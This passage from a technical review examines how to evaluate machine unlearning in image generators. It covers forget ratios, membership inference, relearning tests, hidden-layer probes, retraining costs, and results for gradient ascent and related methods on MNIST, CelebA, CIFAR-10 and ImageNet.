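Since a ruined model has a high loss on everything, a high loss on the forget set proves little. A stricter check is whether that loss matches the retrained model's. Zhao and colleagues tested how much such a match is worth. They trained a small classifier on 4,000 MNIST images, chose 200 of them at random to forget, and adjusted the strength of each method until its loss on those images was within 10 per cent of the retrained model's. These are averages over ten runs:

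| Method | Loss on forget set | Accuracy on forget set | KL divergence from the retrained model | Accuracy of a membership attack | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.173 | 94.0% | 0 | 48.9% | 90.7% |
| Plain ascent | 0.171 | 95.8% | 0.075 | 49.5% | 90.2% |
| Weighted ascent (IMU) | 0.178 | 97.2% | 0.106 | 50.7% | 90.1% |
| Retain-minus-forget | 0.172 | 96.1% | 0.057 | 49.7% | 90.4% |
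| Retain-minus-forget, projected | 0.171 | 96.1% | 0.054 | 49.6% | 90.5% |
| NPO | 0.174 | 95.9% | 0.054 | 49.9% | 90.4% |
| SimNPO | 0.176 | 90.4% | 0.053 | 49.0% | 90.4% |

(Both ascent methods also had a small penalty on large parameters. IMU gives more weight to forget examples with larger gradients.)

The losses are almost equal, but accuracy on the forgotten images ranges from 90.4 to 97.2 per cent, and IMU's outputs are about twice as far from the retrained model's as SimNPO's are. Models with the same average loss can differ in accuracy. For example, a model that gives the right digit a probability of 84 per cent on all 200 images has an average loss of about 0.173 and makes no mistakes. A model that is certain and right on 190 images, but gives the right digit a probability of only 3 per cent on the other ten, has about the same average loss and an accuracy of 95 per cent.

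Zhao and colleagues also matched the methods' losses when the forget set was a whole digit. The methods again differed widely in their outputs and in their accuracy on the forgotten digit, and could all be far from the retrained model. In a separate whole-digit experiment, four methods had losses between 4.37 and 4.40 and misclassified every forgotten image. Yet the root-mean-square difference between their class scores and the retrained model's ranged from 0.009 for SimNPO to 0.509 for the projected method. SimNPO came so close because its forget term had almost no effect by then, so its training was nearly the same as the retrained model's.

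That reference weakens these tests too, because it is again the original model after further training on the retain set. Zhao and colleagues also compared each method with a single reference per run, so it is hard to tell how much of a divergence of 0.05 is ordinary variation between retrained models.

The test also gives some support to plain ascent, since test accuracy was only half a point below the retrained model's. Plain ascent therefore need not ruin a small classifier if it stops at the right loss. Zhao and colleagues took that loss from the retrained model.

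### The forget ratio on broken images

A classifier has to assign even noise to one of the classes it knows, and the class it assigns depends on accidents of its training. If it labels noise as an 8, a VAE that generates only noise has a forget ratio of zero for the 1s. With only two classes, such as male and female, every broken image counts as one or the other, so the forget ratio of a ruined model could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

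This is why Bae and colleagues gave no forget ratio for the noisy faces that plain ascent produced on CelebA. Their other baseline, a reproduction of Moon and colleagues' feature unlearning method, had a forget ratio of 100 per cent, meaning that the classifier labelled every image as male. Its Inception Score was 1.000, the minimum, which means that a recognition network gave every image the same label probabilities. The score is higher when the network gives each image one label with high probability and the labels vary across images. Yet this model had the best FID in the comparison, 15.8, against 29.8 for the original model.

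The Inception Score was unreliable too. The noise from plain ascent scored 1.31, higher than the 1.25 for images from Bae and colleagues' own method. Anyone relying on these two quality measures could have preferred a broken model, though looking at a few dozen images would have shown the problem.

One remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for noise and damaged images. This works only if those images resemble the ones the unlearned model generates, so researchers still need to look at samples.

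The number of images also limits how low a forget ratio the test can establish. If none of 128 generated images is a 1, the true ratio could still be as high as 2.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). With 10,000 images, the number Bae and colleagues used, the upper limit is 0.03 per cent.

Even a forget ratio of zero, measured on good images, shows only that the feature is suppressed under random sampling. Moon and colleagues brought back an unlearned fringe by searching near each random code, and a determined user could do the same.

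### Membership inference

The simplest membership inference attack classifies images with a low loss as training data. Its AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training image has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unseen one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

Mandal and Gottwald ran this attack on their unlearned models. For each class, they compared training images with validation images of the same class. These are the AUCs for the forgotten class:

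| Model | MNIST, digit 1 | CelebA, male faces | ImageNet, golden retrievers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.544 |
| Plain ascent | 0.507 | – | – |
| Ascent-descent | 0.490 | – | – |
| Reversed surgery | 0.467 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| UNO | 0.480 | 0.503 | 0.544 |
| UNO-S | 0.479 | 0.501 | 0.544 |

The original models already scored close to chance, since their loss on the training images was about the same as on unseen images of the same class. A near-chance score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the data have been forgotten. Plain ascent, which had ruined the MNIST model, passed the test as easily as the other methods.

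This version of the attack could not have detected class forgetting. A model retrained without 1s has seen neither the training 1s nor the validation 1s, so the attack should score about 0.5 on it, just as it does on an original model that has not overfitted. Mandal and Gottwald conclude only that unlearning did not increase the privacy risk, and the MNIST and CelebA results support this for attacks based on the loss.

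The ImageNet results are too noisy for firm conclusions. Each class had only 50 validation images, and the 95 per cent interval for the original model's AUC runs from 0.42 to 0.66. Mandal and Gottwald also report the attack's advantage, which is the largest gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates at any threshold. The original model's advantage was 14 percentage points, but with 50 images in each group, chance alone would produce about 12.

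They ran a second attack on the ImageNet model, a diffusion transformer that they had trained to draw Labradors when prompted for golden retrievers. This time the Labrador training images counted as members and the golden retriever images as non-members. The AUC was about 0.53 for every unlearning method, which they again interpreted as a sign of low privacy risk. It could also indicate poor forgetting. A model never trained on golden retrievers would probably have a higher loss on them than on Labradors, which would raise the AUC. They did not try this attack on the VAEs, whose loss differs between classes even before unlearning.

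Membership inference is more useful when the forget set consists of individual images that the original model has overfitted. The target is then the retrained model's score, not the lowest possible score. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) reports an attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers in a test of class unlearning. The attack scored 81 per cent on the original model, 26 per cent on a retrained one, and 4 per cent after unlearning with the Amnesiac method of Graves and colleagues. Both 81 and 4 per cent differ from the retrained model's score, although papers usually present a lower score as better.

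An attacker who kept a copy of the old model can identify deleted examples much more accurately. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, tested this on small linear models whose retrained versions they could compute exactly. An attack that used only the new model did no better than chance. With both models, the attack identified the deleted examples with an AUC of 0.95 when 250 were deleted at once, and 0.9998 when only one was. Gradient ascent is likely to have the same weakness, because after one step of plain ascent with SGD, the difference between the two models is exactly the forget gradient multiplied by the step size.

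### Relearning

A relearning test trains the unlearned model briefly on a few forgotten examples. If it regains the ability much faster than a model retrained without the forgotten data learns it, some of what it had learned was probably still there.

Mandal and Gottwald used 20 forgotten images and 50 training steps. Their score is

score = change in the unlearned model's forget ratio / change in the retrained model's forget ratio

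A score above 1 means that the unlearned model regained more of the class than the retrained model did.

| Method | MNIST, digit 1 | CelebA, male faces |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | 0.000 | – |
| Ascent-descent | 0.315 | – |
| Feature unlearning (Moon and colleagues) | 0.261 | 1.443 |
| Reversed surgery | 0.288 | 1.329 |
| UNO | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S | 0.288 | 1.529 |

Each score comes from one run and 128 generated images. On MNIST, every unlearned model regained the digit more slowly than the retrained model, and Mandal and Gottwald take this as evidence that their methods had removed it. On CelebA, every unlearned model regained 1.3 to 1.5 times as much of the attribute as the retrained model, so they conclude that it was still latent in the unlearned models.

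Plain ascent may have scored 0.000 only because it ruined the model. A VAE that can no longer generate any digit may be unable to learn one in 50 steps, whatever its parameters still encode.

The other MNIST scores are also weaker evidence than they look. They fit whole numbers of images if the count of 1s rose by 111 out of 128 for the retrained model and by 29 to 35 for the others, apart from plain ascent. After 50 steps of training only on 1s, the retrained VAE was therefore drawing almost all 1s. Those unlearned models drew 1s about a quarter of the time, more than twice the digit's share of MNIST. They had also regained the digit, and differed from the retrained model mainly in how often they still drew other digits. Measuring the forget ratio after each of the 50 steps would show which model relearned first, but a single measurement at the end does not.

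The same arithmetic for CelebA gives a rise of 70 images for the retrained model and 93 to 107 for the unlearned ones. The smallest gap, 23 images, is about three times the sampling error, so the choice of 128 images is unlikely to explain it. But there was only one retrained model, and another might have relearned faster or slower.

ImageNet has no relearning scores because retraining a diffusion transformer from scratch would have cost too much. Mandal and Gottwald mention that a concept-erasure method was particularly resistant to relearning in their experiments, but without a retrained model we can't tell how much resistance to expect.

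Yong and colleagues used ten retrained models and measured what happened to the other classes. They trained each CIFAR-10 classifier on five images of the forgotten class until it recognised at least 90 per cent of that class's test images.

| Method | Runs that regained the class | Passes needed | Accuracy on the retained classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
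| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD weakens the parameters that matter most to the forget set, and POUR-D changes the network's hidden features. Models unlearned with either method relearned the class sooner than any retrained model and with less damage to the other classes, which is good evidence that they had kept something useful. The SCRUB model was much faster still, but it got every image of the other classes wrong, probably because it was assigning nearly every image to the forgotten class. Its speed therefore shows little about what it had retained, so a relearning test should report accuracy on the retained classes along with speed.

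### Comparing outputs with retrained models

All these checks are easier to interpret alongside retrained models, whose scores show what to expect. A more thorough check directly compares the unlearned model's outputs with those of a retrained model on forgotten, retained and unseen images. KLoM makes this comparison for classifiers, and a ruined model fails it.

An unlearned model and a retrained one can give the same outputs on the forget set but different outputs on images very close to it. Hsu and colleagues looked for slightly altered copies of forgotten images that the unlearned classifier still classified correctly and the retrained one did not. On CIFAR-10, they found this "residual knowledge" for more than 7 per cent of the forgotten images, using changes too small for a person to notice. Separately retrained models would also classify some altered copies differently from each other,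 so a tester should compare that figure with the rate of disagreement between pairs of retrained models. A similar test for an image generator would make small changes to the random codes or the wording of a prompt and check whether any of them led the generator to produce the forgotten images.

### Whether outputs can prove removal

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score computed from a model's outputs can show that the data are gone. Given any model that passes such a test, one can add the original model's hidden features to one of its layers and connect them to the output with weights of zero. The new model gives the same outputs on every input, so it gets the same score, even though it contains everything the original model had computed about the forgotten data. The result applies to accuracy, membership attacks that query the model, and the distance between its outputs and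 a retrained model's. The construction doesn't require a classifier, so it would also work in the decoder of a VAE.

Such a model would have to be built deliberately, but deleting a class's output unit, as one of the methods compared by Golatkar and colleagues does, produces a simple version of it. In a related result, Yong and colleagues prove that a classifier can match a retrained model's predictions on every training example and still have different hidden features.

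The proofs show that output tests can fail, but not how often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore used 14 methods to make a small MNIST classifier forget the digit 3. Almost all of them cut accuracy on 3s to 0.6 per cent or less, so the researchers could not rank the methods by accuracy. They then trained simple linear models, called probes, on the hidden layers and compared the results with those from five retrained models. Deleting the output unit left every probe's result unchanged. A newly trained output layer recovered more of the digit from models that had unlearned it by gradient methods than from retrained models. Methods that delete selected directions from a layer removed too much, leaving less of the digit recoverable than retraining did. No approximate method matched the retrained models on every probe.

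A similar test on CIFAR-10 shows why the retrained models are needed. The forgotten class was cats, and the researchers trained a new output layer on each model's hidden features.

| Model | Accuracy on cats | Accuracy on cats with a new output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8% | 85.1% |
| Retrained, average of five | 0.0% | 65.8% |
| Training on retained images only | 7.2% | 83.3% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 87.6% |
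| Deleting 128 directions | 3.3% | 0.0% |

A network trained without cat images still learns features from dogs and other animals that are useful for recognising cats, so the right target is about 66 per cent. SalUn, which updates only the parameters most relevant to the forget set, looks perfect when judged by its outputs, but it kept more than a retrained model would have. Deleting directions removed too much, and a tester could detect that too.

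Yong and colleagues compared hidden layers more directly, with a similarity score called CKA. The score is 1 when two networks arrange the same images in the same way, apart from rotation and scale. On the forgotten class, pairs of retrained models scored between 0.78 and 0.84. All seven unlearning methods fell outside that range, with SCRUB at 0.52 and Amnesiac at 0.09.

A mismatch of this kind shows that a model differs from retrained ones, but it doesn't prove that the model remembers the data. Amnesiac had one of the lowest similarities but never regained the class in the relearning test, so its hidden layer may simply have been scrambled. Falling inside the range doesn't prove forgetting either, as Yong and colleagues say.

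Proof that data have been forgotten has to come from how the developer computed the model. In an example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, hand-designed filters turn each image into features, and a linear formula fits the classes using only sums over the training data. To delete an image, the developer subtracts its contribution from the sums and rechecks a few later choices. The result matched full retraining in all 2,400 deletion requests, up to rounding error. The method sacrifices accuracy, reaching only 49 per cent on CIFAR-10. Gradient ascent on a VAE or a diffusion model does not guarantee a match with full retraining.

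Whether suppression is enough depends on who can access the parameters. Good suppression may be enough for a hosted model, because users who can only request images cannot train a new output layer or run a relearning attack. Once the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can do both.

### A minimum set of checks

Someone judging a claim that an image generator has forgotten a class should ask for at least the following:

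1. **Samples from the same random codes** before and after unlearning. If the retained classes are no longer recognisable, the other scores hardly matter.
2. **The forget ratio on about 10,000 images**, with the classifier's error rate. The FID should come with it, measured against real images that exclude the forgotten class.
3. **The original model's score and a ruined model's score on every test.** If either one passes, the test cannot support the claim. A long run of plain ascent is a convenient way to make a ruined model.
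4. **A model trained further on the retain set alone**, for the same length of time. It shows how much of the effect came from the forget term.

These checks can support a claim of suppression, especially if the tester has also searched for codes or prompts that bring the class back. A claim of removal needs more:

5. **Several models retrained from scratch**, which is affordable on MNIST. Five or ten give a rough range for a probe or a similarity score, while KLoM needs about 80.
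6. **Repeated relearning runs** on the same few examples for the unlearned and retrained models, with the forget ratio and the quality of the retained classes at each step.
7. **Probes of every hidden layer**, compared with the range from the retrained models.

For individual images, a membership attack replaces the forget ratio if the attack succeeds on the original model. If a developer cannot retrain any models, the evidence can support a claim that the data have been suppressed, but not that they have been removed.

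## Why most tests use MNIST and other small image sets

*Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) contains the best-known statement that researchers have tried gradient ascent on image generators only at a small scale. It describes methods that maximise the loss on the forget set as "validated only on tiny datasets, like MNIST", citing Bae and colleagues and a 2023 paper by Sun and others, presumably the one on GANs. This was a little unfair, since Bae and colleagues also used CelebA, and the GAN paper included CIFAR-10 and FFHQ. It was also out of date when it appeared, because the same paper ran a loss-maximising baseline on ImageNet-1K and on Places-365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place. *Controllable Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models via ε-Constrained Optimization* (2024) uses a similar baseline on the same three kinds of model as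 that paper.

In later work on diffusion models, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues ran ascent on single training images, including some that Stable Diffusion had memorised (*Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, 2025). *ReTrack* (2025) has similar tests, and *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) deletes 50 images one after another. The table lists ten studies that raised the loss on a forget set in an image generator.

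| Year | Study | Model | Data | Forget set | Role of ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bae and colleagues | VAEs | MNIST (three digits), CelebA | a digit; male faces | plain ascent as baseline, projected ascent as the proposed method |
| 2023 | Heng and Soh | conditional VAE | MNIST | a digit | failed first attempt, with a parameter penalty and replay |
| 2024 | Wu and colleagues | diffusion model | CIFAR-10 | a class | baseline |
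| 2024 | *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models* | diffusion model, VQ-GAN, masked autoencoder | ImageNet-1K, Places-365 | 100 or 50 classes | baseline, with a retain term |
| 2025 | Varshney and Torra | autoencoder that fills in missing parts | CIFAR-10 | a class, or part of one | baseline |
| 2025 | Alberti and colleagues | diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion | MNIST plus a T-shirt, CelebA-HQ, images memorised by Stable Diffusion | single images | plain ascent as baseline, a combined loss as the proposed method |
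| 2025 | *ReTrack* | diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion | CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ, text-image pairs | single images | baseline |
| 2025 | Mandal and Gottwald | VAEs (0.6 and 8.7 million parameters), diffusion transformer (675 million) | MNIST, CelebA, ImageNet-1K | a class or attribute | baseline |
| 2026 | *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* | one-step generators | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | a class | baseline |
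| 2026 | *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* | diffusion models | CelebA-HQ, CIFAR-10 | 50 single images in sequence | baseline |

(A VQ-GAN is an autoencoder trained partly against a discriminator, so it has a loss for each image, unlike an ordinary GAN.)

None of the ten papers proposes plain ascent as a method. Four ran ascent only on images of 64 × 64 pixels or smaller, and the other six also used larger images.

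Tests on VAEs have mainly been small, and the largest VAE in the table has 8.7 million parameters. The same is roughly true of GANs, although the evidence there comes from related methods, a few of which used images of faces at 256 × 256 pixels or more. It is no longer true of diffusion models, and it is not true of language models, since Zhang and colleagues ran plain ascent on one with 7 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the diffusion transformer.

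### The reasons researchers give

One stated reason is that it is hard to verify that a generator has forgotten a single image. Bae and colleagues write that they know of no practical way to tell from a generator's outputs or parameters whether it was trained on a particular image. They therefore chose forget sets that a classifier can count, such as every image of the digit 1 or every male face. Sun and colleagues point out that a GAN can still generate images like the deleted one because it learned from similar images, so they judged single-image deletion by the discriminator's scores instead.

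Mandal and Gottwald give the same reason and add that a proper test would need influence functions, which are hard to compute for models of this kind. Their smallest forget set had 13 images.

This explains why researchers test forgetting on classes. They probably choose digits so often because the tests rely on a classifier, and classifiers make fewer mistakes on digits. Mandal and Gottwald's classifiers were about 98 per cent accurate on MNIST and CelebA but only about 82 per cent accurate on ImageNet. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* uses one with 94 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and one with 89 per cent on ImageNet. Mistakes on ImageNet also tend to be between similar classes, which makes it harder to tell whether a generator has replaced golden retrievers with Labradors.

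The other stated reason is cost. Mandal and Gottwald reported no relearning scores for ImageNet because they considered it prohibitively expensive to train a diffusion transformer from scratch for comparison.

### What a hundred retrained models would cost

Bae and colleagues report that their original VAE took 218.6 seconds to train on three MNIST digits and about 30,000 seconds on CelebA, 137 times as long. Comparing hidden layers might require five retrained models, and computing a KLoM score might require about a hundred.

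| Model | One model | Five models | One hundred models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, three MNIST digits | 3.6 minutes | 18 minutes | 6 hours |
| VAE, CelebA | 8.3 hours | 1.7 days | 35 days |
| Diffusion transformer, ImageNet (rough estimate) | 29 days | 5 months | 8 years |

The last row is an estimate from Mandal and Gottwald's figures. Each step of reversed surgery on the transformer computed two gradients on batches of ten images and took 0.71 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. If an ordinary training step takes half as long, the 7 million steps of the original training would take about 29 days. Training normally uses much larger batches, so the actual time is probably longer.

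These times assume one machine training one model at a time. A laboratory with 35 machines could train the hundred CelebA models in a day. Retraining is somewhat faster than the original training because the retain set is smaller. Without the 1s, for example, the three-digit VAE would train on about a third fewer images.

Every new forget set needs its own retrained models. Retraining for ten forget sets would take about two and a half days on the MNIST digits and nearly a year on CelebA.

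Unlearning itself can be slow on larger images. Sun and colleagues took 361 seconds to remove 64 images from their MNIST GAN, using retained images and the average image as the replacement. The same procedure on FFHQ took 300,175 seconds, or about three and a half days, and still missed their target. Few researchers would repeat such a long experiment ten times.

### Reasons they do not give

Other explanations are inferences from what researchers did. One is that they reuse tests from earlier papers. Mandal and Gottwald made their VAEs forget the digit 1 and male faces, as Bae and colleagues had. Wu and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 diffusion model forget aeroplanes, as Heng and Soh had. A new method has to beat the older ones, and the easiest way to show this is on the data that the older papers used. The comparison also includes plain ascent, which *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models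 via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* calls a "foundational baseline".

Larger tests can also spread from one paper to the next. *ReTrack* uses single faces from CelebA-HQ and memorised images from Stable Diffusion, much as Alberti and colleagues did before it.

The need for repeated runs is probably another reason to use small image sets. The forget ratio varied so much between Bae and colleagues' three runs of plain ascent on MNIST that they would have needed about 13 runs for the average drop to be twice its standard error. Plain ascent is quick to repeat on either data set, at about one second per run on MNIST and 97 seconds on CelebA. But a fair comparison requires repeating the other methods too. In the same experiments, the feature unlearning method of Moon and colleagues took 166 seconds per run on MNIST and 80,000 on CelebA, so 13 runs would take 36 minutes on MNIST and 12 days on CelebA.

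Plain ascent also fails so early that a larger trial may seem pointless. If five or fifty steps ruin a VAE that generates digits, a researcher has little reason to spend a week of computing time finding out whether they ruin a larger model. That choice is reasonable, but the small VAE's failure is weak evidence about larger models, which may respond differently to the same number of steps.

Some larger trials also have no published results. Mandal and Gottwald ran plain ascent on their ImageNet transformer but did not report the results because, they say, it collapsed. Other researchers may have done the same without mentioning it, in which case the published experiments understate how often people have tried ascent at scale.

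### What small tests hide

Most of the small tests forget a whole class, which makes ascent look better than it would on an ordinary deletion request. A VAE retrained without any 1s has never learned to draw them, so its loss on 1s should be higher than the original model's. Ascent therefore at least starts in the right direction. (The difference may be modest in an autoencoder, as it was in the one that Munawar and colleagues trained without 3s and 5s.)

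When the forgotten images are a random subset of the training set, retraining without them should raise their loss only to the level of unseen images, by the same reasoning as Lemma 1. In small VAEs, training images and unseen images already have almost the same loss. For Mandal and Gottwald's original MNIST model, a training image of a digit other than 1 had a lower loss than a held-out one in 53.4 per cent of pairs. For female faces in CelebA the figure was 49.7 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Deleting a few hundred random images from either model should therefore change their loss by close to zero, so almost any visible effect of ascent would be an overshoot.

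Memorised images are an exception. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* explains that the training loss on such examples is too low and that ascent can reduce the overfitting. But a small VAE that treats training and unseen images alike has little overfitting to reduce. Large diffusion models memorise and reproduce particular training images, which is why Alberti and colleagues wanted to delete single images. A test on a small VAE therefore leaves out memorisation, one of the main reasons for deleting single images.

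Forgetting a random subset also leaves images similar to the forgotten ones in the retain set. If the forget set contains a hundred 1s, thousands of other 1s remain, and ascent on the hundred is likely to raise the loss on the rest. If the forget set contains every 1, most of this damage is intended, because the images most similar to the forgotten ones are also in the forget set.

The usual score also doesn't penalize forgetting too much. A decoder that draws 1s far worse than a retrained one gets the same forget ratio, zero, as a decoder that matches the retrained one. If the model had to forget a random subset of the data instead, this overshoot would count as an error.

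MNIST makes it unusually easy to count images by class. Each image shows one digit on a plain background, and Mandal and Gottwald's classifier needed only 159,410 parameters to tell the digits apart. Photographs are harder to separate into classes. When Mandal and Gottwald replaced golden retrievers in ImageNet, images of other classes changed noticeably but still belonged to their classes, so counting images by class would have missed the change.

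Results can change even when the dataset is only slightly harder. Sun and colleagues also removed 64 images using the original GAN's output in place of retained images. The FID rose only from 3.29 to 3.67 on MNIST, but from 5.35 to 18.59 on CIFAR-10. Someone who saw only the MNIST result might conclude that the method hardly needs retained data. Similarly, in the relearning tests, UNO appeared to remove its target on MNIST but to suppress it on CelebA.

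### The case for small tests

One argument for small tests is that a model that takes little compute to train can be compared exactly with a retrained one, as often as necessary. Alberti and colleagues, for example, trained a diffusion model on MNIST with one picture of a T-shirt mixed in at a rate of 1 per cent, then tried to make the model forget the T-shirt. For comparison, they also trained a model without it. They averaged their results over five random seeds.

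| Model | Negative log-likelihood of the T-shirt | T-shirts among the samples | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.74% | 9.6 |
| Retrained | 6.17 | 0% | 9.6 |
| Further training without the T-shirt | 1.19 | 0.04% | 9.5 |
| SISS | 8.09 | 0% | 9.2 |
| Plain ascent | 15.79 | not available | 1.3 |

SISS, the paper's own method, combines training on the retained images with a restrained ascent term. A higher negative log-likelihood means the model assigns the T-shirt a lower likelihood.

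These numbers are informative because they can be compared with a retrained model's. Further training almost stopped the model from drawing T-shirts, but its likelihood for the T-shirt stayed close to the original model's, so this was mostly suppression. Plain ascent went far past the retrained model's value and ruined the digits within 100 steps. SISS kept the digits but also overshot the retrained model's value of 6.17, going from 1.00 to 8.09. Alberti and colleagues count the higher value as an improvement even on retraining, although they also call retraining the gold standard. Their tables for CelebA-HQ have no retrained model, so a reader could not notice such a problem there.

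The T-shirt is still an easy case for ascent. Nothing else in the training data looks like it, so a model retrained without it assigns it a low probability, as it would a whole missing class. A randomly chosen 7 would be a harder test, and MNIST is one of the few image sets on which it would be practical to train a hundred models without that image.

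## Results on larger image models and on language models

An unlearning method can scale in three senses: its steps remain computationally practical as the model grows, the model keeps its quality, and the data are gone. Plain gradient ascent meets the first at any size because each step needs only one gradient on one batch of the data to be forgotten, while the retain-minus-forget objective needs two gradients. A few dozen steps of either take almost no compute compared with the original training, even for a model with billions of parameters. Keeping quality and removing the data are harder, and a method can succeed at one while failing at the other.

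### One-step generators

A one-step generator turns noise directly into a finished image. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* tests unlearning on two such generators, the Consistency Trajectory Model (CTM) and MeanFlow. It assumes the developer has the trained model but none of the retained images.

On CIFAR-10, the paper unlearned automobiles, frogs and ships in separate runs. It measured removal as the percentage fall in the number of generated images that a classifier assigns to the class. For quality, it computed the FID between 45,000 generated images and the 45,000 real training images of the other nine classes. These are the results for plain ascent:

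| Model | Class | Fall in images of the class | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM | automobiles | 88% | 4.5 | 160.0 |
| CTM | frogs | 39% | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| CTM | ships | 95% | 4.4 | 208.8 |
| CTM | average | 74% | 4.6 | 147.0 |
| MeanFlow | automobiles | 93% | 7.7 | 115.6 |
| MeanFlow | frogs | 61% | 9.2 | 47.4 |
| MeanFlow | ships | 86% | 7.1 | 49.1 |
| MeanFlow | average | 80% | 8.0 | 70.7 |

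Both models were badly damaged, so the removal figures are hard to trust. If the classifier spread broken images evenly over the ten classes, each class's share would barely fall. The share of frogs fell least in both models, perhaps because the classifier tends to label broken images as frogs.

The paper's own method, UOT-Unlearn, trains the generator further without raising its training loss. It first averages the features of 512 images of the unwanted class. If a generated image's features are too close to that average, training adds a penalty that shrinks as the features move away from the average and reaches zero at a fixed distance. For any other image, the penalty is its squared difference from the image the original generator produced from the same noise. A second network, much like a GAN's discriminator, rewards images that resemble the original generator's.

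The comparison also includes Variational Diffusion Unlearning (VDU), which combines ascent with a penalty for moving each parameter. These are averages over the three classes:

| Method | CTM: fall in class | CTM: FID | MeanFlow: fall in class | MeanFlow: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | 74% | 147.0 | 80% | 70.7 |
| VDU | 51% | 57.1 | 52% | 57.9 |
| Selective Amnesia | 73% | 51.6 | 81% | 41.5 |
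| SalUn | 61% | 42.0 | 76% | 32.7 |
| UOT-Unlearn | 86% | 7.0 | 92% | 19.5 |

Plain ascent did the most damage, but Selective Amnesia and SalUn also did a lot, although neither raises the loss here. This may be partly because the paper had to adapt all these baselines to one-step generators. VDU scales its penalty by how much each parameter varied between copies saved during training. Only the final copy was available, so the paper made four more by fine-tuning it gently, and these may vary much less than real training checkpoints do. SalUn normally updates about half of the parameters, but this ruined the one-step models, so the paper cut the share to 5 per cent.

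UOT-Unlearn also had an advantage over plain ascent because it could use images from the original generator as a guide, while ascent used only the forget set. Ascent combined with training on generated images would have been a fairer comparison. UOT-Unlearn also does not work equally well at every setting. Raising the weight on its forgetting penalty from 1 to 5 removed fewer ships from CTM's output and made its images worse.

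The paper then tested unlearning on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, trying to make a MeanFlow model that takes a class label as input forget goldfish. The original model's FID on 36 other classes of aquatic animals was 11.6. It rose to 79.9 after plain ascent and to 20.2 after UOT-Unlearn, which cut the number of recognisable goldfish by 85 per cent. The paper gives no percentage for ascent and describes its removal of goldfish only as moderate. In this test of one class and one model, ascent harmed a large generator about as badly as it had harmed the small ones.

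### Replacing one dog breed with another

The diffusion transformer that Mandal and Gottwald used has 675 million parameters and can generate images of any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Plain ascent and ascent-descent both made it collapse. The other methods had to make the model generate Labradors when asked for golden retrievers, which is a different and easier task than deletion.

For this task, they replaced the usual retain loss with the sum of two losses on Labrador photographs, one using the label "golden retriever" and the other "Labrador". They then applied reversed surgery and UNO, which penalises alignment between the retain and forget gradients, to this sum. The forget loss used golden retrievers labelled correctly. Each run lasted up to 100 steps, with batches of ten images. They counted the model as having unlearned once a classifier recognised golden retrievers in fewer than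 18 per cent of the images generated with that label.

For comparison, they included ESD, a concept-erasure method that trains a diffusion model to steer away from a label, at two strengths.

| Method | Time to unlearn | Time per step | Golden retrievers left after five steps | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | – | 12.7 |
| Reversed surgery | 7.6 s | 0.71 s | 70% | 12.3 |
| UNO | 6.4 s | 1.82 s | 0% | 11.8 |
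| UNO-S | 6.5 s | 1.27 s | 7% | 12.0 |
| ESD, weaker setting | 6.6 s | 0.36 s | 63% | 11.6 |
| ESD, stronger setting | 2.0 s | 0.35 s | 14% | 13.1 |

At this scale, UNO was only 1.2 times as fast as reversed surgery, compared with about 18 times as fast on MNIST. Reversed surgery's times varied by more than two seconds between runs, so this difference could be due to chance. UNO still needed the fewest steps, between three and four on average, but each step took 2.6 times as long. The stronger version of ESD finished in a third of the time.

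The measurements also raise doubts about whether UNO's penalty causes the forgetting. The cosine between the retain and forget gradients was about 0.8 before unlearning, and it fell under both UNO and reversed surgery, even though reversed surgery has no such penalty. This drop may therefore be partly a result of replacing the breed. Training on the two Labrador losses alone would show how much the penalty adds. Mandal and Gottwald expect this training to take much longer than surgery, but they didn't include it in their comparison.

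A cosine of 0.8 between the forget and retain gradients may help explain why ascent-descent collapsed. By the earlier formula for safe weights, a pair of ascent and descent steps lowers the retain loss only while the forget gradient is less than 1.25 times as long as the retain gradient. A run could start within this range and soon leave it.

The method also worked in two harder replacement tests. One replaced a dog with a moped, which has almost nothing in common with it. The other used only 13 images of either class, though the pictures became less varied when there were only 13 replacement images.

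These are good results for suppression under a label, but they don't show that the model has lost what it learned about golden retrievers. It could already draw Labradors, so a few changes to how it processes one label could be enough to produce these results. Retraining a transformer without golden retrievers would also not teach it to draw Labradors for that label.

### Models that complete pictures

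*Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models* also works at this scale, with models that fill in missing parts of a picture. Its loss-maximising baseline includes a retain term, so it doesn't test plain gradient ascent.

In Varshney and Torra's much smaller autoencoder, gradient ascent was useful only as a first stage before training on retained images. This two-stage procedure might not work on a large model, because the second stage would have to repair a much larger network, usually with only a small sample of its training data.

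### SISS and ReTrack

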